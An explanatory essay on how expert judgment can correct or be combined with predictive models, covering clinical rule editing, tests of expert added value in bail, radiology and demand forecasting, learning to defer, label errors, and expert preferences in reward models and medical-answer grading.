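Analysts usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the dataset that they kept out of training. This part has the same flaws as the rest. Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care, and 20% would die if doctors sent them home. The original model predicts 5%, and an expert changes this to 20%. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², and lower is better:

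| Patients | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out asthmatics, treated in intensive care | 0.048 | 0.070 |
| Asthmatics sent home | 0.183 | 0.160 |

The edit makes the model worse on the held-out records and better for the decision that doctors have to make.

Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal in an experiment with 43 students. They trained models on one set of cases and gave the students background knowledge based on another. On cases like those in the training data, models that students had edited by hand were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for unedited models. On cases like those behind the students' knowledge, the edited models were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for unedited models. Whether an edit helps therefore depends on which cases the model will be used on.

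A fairer test uses data without the suspected flaw. Data from later years can reveal a pattern that has stopped holding, as with the clotting test in Münster. Another hospital's data can help if that hospital treats patients differently. Randomly assigning asthmatics to less care would settle the question but would usually be unethical. Wang, Kale and colleagues regard test accuracy as secondary and plan to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

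In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tested expert pruning at a second site. Their model predicts whether a child in intensive care will successfully come off a ventilator 12 hours later. It consists of 46 rules, each describing a group of patients. Twenty-five clinicians rated each group's chance of success without seeing the model's prediction. The researchers ranked the rules twice, once by the clinicians' ratings and once by the success rates in the data, then divided the difference in rank by the spread of the clinicians' ratings. A rule was therefore most suspect when the clinicians gave similar ratings but ranked it far from where the data did.

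| Rules removed | AUC in the original unit | AUC in a second unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.795 |

Removing the three most disputed rules slightly lowered accuracy in the original unit but raised it in the second. An analyst who looked only at the original unit would have rejected the edit. The gain in the second unit was statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues consider it too small to matter to patients. Removing seven or more rules clearly lowered accuracy in the original unit and no longer clearly raised it in the second.

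The most disputed rule described a group in which no child in the training data had come off the ventilator successfully. The clinicians expected this group to do better than average. Its success rate was 20% among later patients in the same unit and 40% in the second unit, so they were right to distrust the rule. But their reason may have been wrong, since Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misunderstood the part of the rule about time on the ventilator.

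Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. Clinicians reviewed 389 rules for predicting dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen, and the final model kept 180. The F1 score, which combines the share of events caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 at the original hospital. At an American hospital, the final model scored 0.53, compared with at most 0.48 for the random forest that the rules came from. But the researchers don't report how the full set of 389 rules scored there, so the experts' contribution to that gain is unclear. Clinicians also decided which episodes counted as events, which may have favoured rules that clinicians like.

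### Surprising patterns that may be true

The reviewed model in that study caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events at the American hospital, typically 20 minutes in advance. The random forest, with its alarm threshold set to maximise F1, caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes in advance, but raised more false alarms. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that the reviewed model may miss so many events partly because the experts chose rules cautiously. Some of the rules they discarded may have described real early signs.

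Experts can also lose information by simplifying. For the 1990s pneumonia project, doctors had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Some people remove a pattern from a model even when it makes sense to them. In a test of GAM Changer, seven data scientists edited a model of loan repayment. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One of them did so because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt, which is a judgment about fairness that repayment data could not disprove.

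Studies that test corrections only on known errors can't detect this kind of loss. In *IDEA* (2026), a framework that turns a language model's decision into a list of weighted factors, experts edited the factors for 100 cases the system had got wrong. Their edits corrected 38 cases, while giving the same advice in words to a language model corrected 12. The test included no cases the system had got right, so it couldn't measure how many correct decisions the edits would have made wrong.

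Asthma itself may be an example of a surprising pattern that is sometimes true. Doctors expected it to make COVID-19 more dangerous, but *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* found no increase in deaths among hospital patients with asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found that such patients in Spain had 22% lower odds of dying than other COVID-19 patients. One possible reason is that some people with allergies have less ACE2, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports a similar pattern in severe sepsis, where 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma.

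None of these studies shows that asthma protects anyone, since asthmatics may have received earlier care here too. But a doctor who remembers the pneumonia case might delete the pattern from a COVID-19 model without investigating it, even though it could be true. The case for editing the pneumonia model depends on where hospitals sent asthmatics, which admission records can confirm. Anyone editing a COVID-19 model would need equally specific evidence about how asthmatics were treated.

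## Letting experts override single predictions

Editing a model can change its predictions for many patients, but a doctor may have no objection to the model as a whole and want to override it only for the patient in front of her.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) traces the case against overrides to the psychologist Paul Meehl. Since his 1954 book on the subject, researchers have repeatedly found that simple formulas match or beat experts at prediction. Meehl later said that few disputes in social science had produced so many different studies with the same result.

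Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. An expert who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because broken legs are too rare for it to include and this one will keep him at home. But an expert who may override at will can mistake almost any unusual detail for an equally decisive one.

### What the expert has to add

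Let X be everything the model sees about a case, Y the outcome, and Ŷ the expert's judgment. If the model already makes the best possible use of X, overrides can help only if, for some cases,

$$P(Y \mid X, \hat{Y}) \neq P(Y \mid X)$$

This means that the expert's judgment still helps predict the outcome once we know everything the model knows.

Suppose 100 patients look identical to a model, and 30 of them are seriously ill. The model's best prediction is a 30% risk for each patient. A doctor examines them and flags 40, of whom 24 are ill. Only 6 of the other 60 are ill, so the risk is 60% for flagged patients and 10% for the rest. Using these risks instead of 30% for everyone lowers the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. If 12 of the 40 flagged patients and 18 of the other 60 had been ill, the risk would be 30% in both groups, and her flags would not improve the predictions.

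An expert can meet this condition and still predict worse than the model. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) imagine an outcome that depends on one recorded and one unrecorded factor. The model uses the exact value of the recorded factor. The expert sees only whether each factor is high or low, and her predictions include some random error. The model may well be more accurate, but only the expert knows anything about the unrecorded factor. Comparing their accuracy therefore can't show whether she has something to contribute.

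Real models rarely make the best use of X, so an expert can also help by interpreting X better than the model does. A better model could make that help unnecessary, but no model can use a fact that nobody recorded.

### Swapping predictions between similar patients

Alur and colleagues turn the condition into a statistical test. The analyst pairs up cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the model sees. For each pair, he flips a coin and swaps the expert's two predictions if it lands heads. If the expert knows nothing beyond X, her accuracy should be about the same after the swaps. The analyst repeats the coin flips 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets in which the expert does at least as well as she did in the original data, with ties broken at random.

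The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or came back to hospital in that time.

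| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of high-risk patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors seem to have had useful information that the formula lacked, even though the formula looks at least as good overall. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, there were 23 in which swapping the doctors' two decisions would have changed the number of correct ones. In 21 of these, the doctors had admitted the right patient and sent the right one home. If they had no extra information, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a result this good would happen about once in 30,000 tries. The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but don't count toward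 the score.

A positive result doesn't show which patients need a doctor's opinion. In Alur and colleagues' later analysis, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups whose members had identical characteristics, and most groups were too small to analyse separately. The test also needs similar cases, which are hard to find when a model uses hundreds of variables or an image.

A more serious limitation is that the test requires the expert's decision not to change the outcome. In the emergency study, a different specialist usually decided on later treatment, which reduces the problem. In the pneumonia records, the problem would be severe. For example, if two patients look the same in the records and the doctor correctly sends the sicker one to intensive care, where he survives, the test would count her decision as a false alarm.

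### Using the expert only where models can't tell cases apart

Exact matches are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for larger groups of cases that are effectively the same to a whole class of models. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

$$\left|\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X),\, Y \mid X \in S\big)\right| \le \alpha$$

where α is small. Within such a group, no available model's predictions rise and fall with the outcome by more than a trivial amount. The models can still contribute by sorting cases into groups, since one group may be much riskier than another.

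The analyst then fits a simple regression within each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. If her judgment is unrelated to the outcome there, its coefficient is zero and the method ignores her. Otherwise the regression's expected squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

$$4\operatorname{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$$

In the 100-patient example, the covariance between the doctor's flag and illness is 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. With α at zero, this guarantees an improvement of about 0.058, and the actual one was 0.06.

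The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists were no better than the models overall. But in one group of 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, all eight models diagnosed atelectasis in every patient. The radiologists disagreed with some of these diagnoses, and their answers were related to the correct ones.

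The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The models were therefore right about 106. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, so she was right about 107. The second was right about 97 and the third about 107. Letting any of them simply overrule the models would have added at most one correct diagnosis.

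Experts' answers are more useful as evidence than as overrides. When the first radiologist said that a lung was normal, the chance that it was normal rose from 28% to 51%. That is a good reason to order another test. A regression would use the answer to adjust the prediction moderately, whereas an override would reverse it completely.

In a second experiment, people looked at photos of groups that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm. Even so, their guesses helped predict success among photos that the algorithm scored alike.

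### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Hospitals and courts usually show the prediction to a professional and let her decide, and rarely combine the two judgments by regression. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied this arrangement in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A risk score generated a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

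A judge may override the score because she expects a defendant to behave differently than it predicts, or because she would accept more or less risk than its designers. To isolate the first kind of disagreement, which is about facts rather than values, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed a court date or been arrested again.

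Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used the way the court assigns cases to estimate misconduct rates. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on shift, so judges working at the same times see similar defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be a fair estimate of the rate for all defendants. No single judge provides a precise enough estimate, so the researchers plotted all 62 judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the fitted line to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

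Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, which is higher than the estimated rate for all defendants. Releasing everyone would still have raised total misconduct, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

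These figures depend on extending the line correctly. Without the random assignment, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any behaviour by the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Counting only missed court dates, or weighting offences by their cost to society, gave similar results.

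### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges, about six people, beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify these six with confidence, but the differences between judges persist over time. When the misconduct rate estimated from a judge's early cases was one percentage point higher than the algorithm's, the rate in that judge's later cases was, on average, 0.69 points higher.

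The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and were no more experienced. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group. Both groups used the risk score in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used other information.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to recent cases. After hearing that a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, they became stricter with unrelated defendants. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

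In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. Angelova and colleagues call the evidence on what separates the two groups suggestive, which is fair given how few judges were in the better group.

Much of this extra information was in a written report that included charges, housing and an officer's notes. The judges generally decided from this report, before the hearing. The algorithm didn't use those details, but a later version could, which might remove some of the better judges' advantage.

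A court could restrict overrides to judges with good records, much as performance weighting gives more weight to experts who score well on test questions. But the court would need many randomly assigned cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

### Why good advice can fail to help

Radiologists often have useful information that an AI system lacks, such as a patient's symptoms and blood tests. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how well radiologists combine such information with an AI's predictions. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

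Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference diagnosis. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the reference diagnosis. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

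$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction favours the condition being present. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, Bayes' rule sets both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own assessment, to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not and the AI provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 90%, but a typical radiologist in this model would estimate about 64%.

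Underweighting good advice should only make it less helpful. The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. On its own, the AI's prediction is a reason to raise the estimate above 10%. But a radiologist who has already seen the same shadow and put the chance at 60% may need to lower her estimate. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading meant updating in the wrong direction. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, likewise define the value of AI advice by what it adds to the information a person already has.

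People also fail to adjust their trust from case to case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants in an online experiment to forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

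Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100, and a manager who knows about an unrecorded promotion correctly forecasts 140. Averaging the two gives 120, only half of the correction needed. For the next product, she has no special knowledge and guesses 120, while the algorithm correctly forecasts 100. The average is then 110, which is wrong by half as much as her guess.

Showing participants which information the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%. Training them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced it by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking the manager how far the algorithm should move its forecast to allow for what only she knows, rather than asking her for a forecast. She would answer "up 40" for the first product and "no change" for the second.

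### The Swedish mammography trial

AI assistance improved results in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. AI assistance did not increase false alarms, and interim results had shown that it cut reading work by 44%.

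The AI advised radiologists and helped decide whether one or two of them should read each mammogram. The trial shows that the whole system worked, but it can't separate the effect of informing radiologists better from the effect of directing their attention to the right women. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the X-ray experiment, where every radiologist read every assigned case.

The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which are a better test of accuracy than another radiologist's opinion. These were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have appeared later, but others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The drop in cancers between screenings is therefore a better measure of benefit than the rise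 in detection, but it is much less certain.

### Training a model to hand over cases

Instead of leaving the expert to decide when to step in, a developer can train the model to decide when to ask her. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. For a case with features x, let M be the expert's answer. The ideal rule hands over the case if

$$P(M = Y \mid x) > \max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about a case like this, and the right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. If the model assigns its best answer a 70% probability and experts get 80% of similar cases right, the expert should decide. The developer can also require the expert's chance to be higher by a minimum margin, to allow for the cost of her time.

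To learn when to hand a case to the expert, the program needs past cases with their features, the expert's answer and the correct answer. During training, "hand over" is one more answer that the model can give. The program penalises the model for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The model can then specialise in cases where the expert does poorly.

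Agarwal and colleagues worked out a simpler rule of this kind for one lung condition, based only on the AI's prediction. When a missed diagnosis did enough harm, the best policy left the cases where the AI was confident to the AI and involved a radiologist in the other 51%. In most of these, radiologists did better without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists updated by Bayes' rule, the best policy would show them the prediction much more often.

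A deferral rule can't detect cases like Meehl's broken leg because its only input is x. It can learn that experts do well with a certain kind of patient, but not that this particular patient has told the doctor something important. An expert who sees only the cases the model defers can't raise such information about the others. A hospital that uses deferral therefore still needs a way for doctors to override predictions in cases the model didn't send them.

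The rule also assumes that experts will perform as they did in the training data, but their performance may change once they know they are getting only the difficult cases. If the experts in that data judged only the cases they chose, their answers provide little evidence of how they would do on the rest.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods require the correct answers, which machine-learning researchers call labels. Random mistakes in the labels lower the measured accuracy of every expert and model but don't change their ranking. Systematic mistakes are worse because a model trained on the labels learns to repeat them.

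Suppose that, for a certain kind of X-ray, 30% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong in a way that the model can learn. The model matches the labels 95% of the time, and an expert matches the truth 90% of the time. If their remaining errors are independent of the mistakes in the labels, the results are:

| | Matches the labels | Matches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 68% |
| Expert | 66% | 90% |

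A deferral rule trained on these labels would assign every such case to the model, although the expert is far more accurate. A manager who used the same labels to decide which experts may override the model would make a similar mistake. An expert who made exactly the same errors as the labellers would get a perfect score but be right only 70% of the time.

The pneumonia records would cause this problem even though they list every death correctly. The asthmatics in them got intensive care, which lowered their death rate, so a doctor who says asthma is dangerous looks like a poor forecaster. The deferral rule would therefore learn not to defer to her on asthmatics.

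The swapping test has the same weakness, because it measures information about the recorded outcome. In the study of collapsed lungs, the "correct" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists. The three radiologists tested saw only the X-ray, so their advantage over the models may partly reflect training they shared with the voters.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the reference diagnosis came from five specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the clinical history. Participants who also saw the history might agree with the specialists more often, even where the history was misleading. Agarwal and colleagues checked their results against several other reference diagnoses, but these too were radiologists' opinions. The researchers argue that many chest conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors order the tests that do exist mostly for patients they already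 suspect are ill.

The bail study doesn't rely on opinions, but a new arrest isn't the same as a new crime. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a judge who correctly sees that people there are no more dangerous than others will look too lenient. Uneven policing probably doesn't explain the main finding, though, because the results for missed court dates are similar.

As with a biased survey, a small random sample with reliable outcomes can reveal the problem. If errors are independent and the accuracies are those in the table, the expert's true lead over the model is 22 percentage points. Fifty randomly chosen X-rays with reliable diagnoses would measure that lead with a standard error of about 8 points, which is usually enough to show that the ranking based on the labels was backwards.

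## Expert judgment in value models

Testing an expert's overrides requires reliable outcomes, such as a death or a missed court date, which value models usually lack. When developers train a reward model on experts' choices between answers, any bias in an expert's choices is also a bias in the data, so her judgment can't be used to correct it.

### Fitting scores to choices

The standard formula that turns a lead in score into the probability of a choice is called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

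$$-\sum_{\text{choices}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Suppose 100 doctors compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. The model fits these votes best when A's score is log(73/27), or about 1, higher than B's. If 73 of another 100 doctors prefer B to a third answer, C, then B's score is also about 1 higher than C's. A's score is therefore about 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 88% of doctors would prefer A to C, though nobody compared them. A neural network calculates scores from the text, so it can also score answers that no doctor has seen.

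Suppose a short, correct answer deserves a lead of 1 over a rambling one that is 300 words longer, but the doctors' preference for length adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score for every extra 100 words. The short answer's lead in their choices is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and only 38% of the doctors pick it. Asking more doctors with the same preference would only confirm the 38%, as with a biased survey.

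### Estimating error rates without known answers

Cooke's classical model scores experts on questions with known answers. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that does not need known answers. It starts by taking the majority vote on each case as the truth and counts how often each labeller disagrees with it. It then recalculates the probable truth, giving more weight to the labellers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

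This works because the rates at which labellers agree reveal how accurate they are. Suppose labeller i answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability aᵢ, whichever answer is right, and the labellers' errors are independent. Then

$$2 \times P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

If labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the left side is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so labeller 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for labeller 2 and 70% for labeller 3.

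Suppose instead that the labellers are asked whether an answer is correct, but all three judge whether it sounds confident, which matches correctness in 70% of cases. They agree with each other just as often as before, so the method again estimates their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%, when the true figures are 66%, 62% and 58%. A fourth labeller who checks the facts and is right 95% of the time would get an estimate of 68%, the lowest of the four.

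Calibration questions would expose this error, because their answers come from outside the group. Such questions exist for judging whether an answer is correct, but there may be no answer key for judging whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one.

### What can be checked in a value judgment

An analyst can still test some parts of a value judgment. He can show the expert the same pair of answers a month later, or in the opposite order, and see whether she chooses the same one. He can check the facts her choice relies on, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. He can also see whether she keeps her view after hearing objections, and whether other experts reach the same view independently. Passing these tests doesn't prove that she is right, since a labeller who always picks the longer answer would also pass the tests of consistency.

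*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how much of a disagreement can come from checkable causes. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

A language model sorted the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, and in 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Rereading, a literature search or an experiment could in principle settle these. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, a difference no experiment can settle. The rest came from unclear text, ambiguity about the task and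 other causes.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, researchers agreed 68% of the time on judgments held with strong confidence. Confidence seems to have mattered at least as much as discussion, since researchers already agreed on 59% of strongly held judgments beforehand, and overall agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. The 68% is also based on just 65 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be due to chance.

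For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Because both figures come from clear cases, they are weak evidence of how often experts agree on a typical pair.

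The best model in the August 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, so it must have done worse than chance on the other 18. The models saw the researchers' instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answers its prompt, but they focused on it anyway.

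A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The published timetable supports the calculation. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark measures whether a model agrees with quick expert judgments, not whether those judgments pick the more useful project.

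### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes a designer writes the reward herself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that she has only certain situations in mind when she does so. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants, and assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those situations:

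$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here V is the true reward a robot would earn in the training situations by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target. In training, it can take a dirt path in 6 minutes or cross three patches of grass in 4 minutes. The designer writes a reward function with a penalty of 1 per minute and 2 per patch of grass. She never thinks of lava, so its penalty in the function is 0. Before seeing her function, the robot considers it equally likely that the true penalty for grass is 2 or 0. It gives lava a 20% chance of having a true penalty of 10 and an 80% chance of having none.

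If the true penalty for grass is 2, writing 2 sends the robot along the dirt, for a true reward of −6, and writing 0 sends it across the grass, for −10. With β = 1, she writes 2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. If grass truly has no penalty, the two rewards are −6 and −4, and she writes 2 with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. The posterior probability that the penalty for grass is 2 is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. The training map has no lava, so the penalty for lava doesn't affect how well any written reward works there, and the probability that lava is dangerous stays at 20%.

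The robot then encounters a new map, with a 3-minute route across one patch of lava and a 6-minute route along dirt. If it takes the written reward literally, it crosses the lava. It also crosses if it maximises the expected reward, since −3 − 0.2 × 10 = −5 is better than −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward that remains plausible. The lava route's reward could then be as low as −13, so the robot stays on the dirt.

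In their simulations, this approach greatly reduced trips into lava, even when the robot had no lava sensor and only unlabelled measurements of the terrain. It worked less well when a classifier had first sorted every patch into a familiar type. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

The method protects against the designer's omissions much better than against her mistaken beliefs. If she wrongly believes that the robot must stay off the grass, the robot will assign 89% probability to that belief. A higher β would raise that probability. In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret β as the number of demonstrations the robot acts as if it had seen, much like the effective sample size of a prior. They assume that designers' errors are independent and leave systematic errors to later work.

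### Learning values from people who make mistakes

Other methods infer a reward from what people do, which requires a model of how people choose. Suppose someone can stop at a reward of 1 or walk three more steps to a goal worth θ. She is short-sighted, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward for her, so she stops whenever θ is below 8. If she stops, a program that assumes each step reduces a reward's value by only 10% will infer that θ is below 1.4, because it attributes her choice to a lack of interest in the goal rather than to impatience.

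*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people are rational apart from random errors makes inferences about their values from their behavior much less accurate. Modeling the right type of irrationality often improved these inferences a lot, even if its assumed strength was wrong. A psychologist who knows that people are short-sighted, but not by how much, can therefore contribute a lot.

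*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the model of a person can affect the reward inferred from their behaviour. Its first result is that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the dataset.

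Their second result assumes that behaviour depends on the reward in a well-behaved way. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as the reward changes, it never becomes more attractive again. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times D$$

where D is the average divergence between the assumed and the actual behaviour, and c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error. The formula has no term for the number of demonstrations, so collecting more of them doesn't remove an error that comes from a wrong model.

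The researchers also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the assumed model of the pilot moved from near-perfect play toward a realistic imitation of the players. This result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which their assumption fails, and warn that someone who relies on the formula there could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

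### Physicians' criteria for medical answers

Experts can also break their judgment into explicit criteria, known as a rubric. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion describes something an answer should do or avoid and is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, a language model, checks which criteria an answer meets.

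*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked whether answers met certain shared criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of judgments as "met", so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore modestly better than chance.

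Differences in leniency between physicians explain just 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The choice of criterion explains 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Estimating each physician's reliability would therefore probably not help much here, especially because 94% of cases had only two graders, which leaves no majority when they disagree.

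Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Asking about the patient's age or medication might therefore resolve some disagreements, although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. Nobody graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the rest comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. It could be a lot, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of borderline breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

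*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than physicians agree with each other (0.707 versus 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for a typical physician in grading, but it doesn't show that the grading criteria cover everything that matters.

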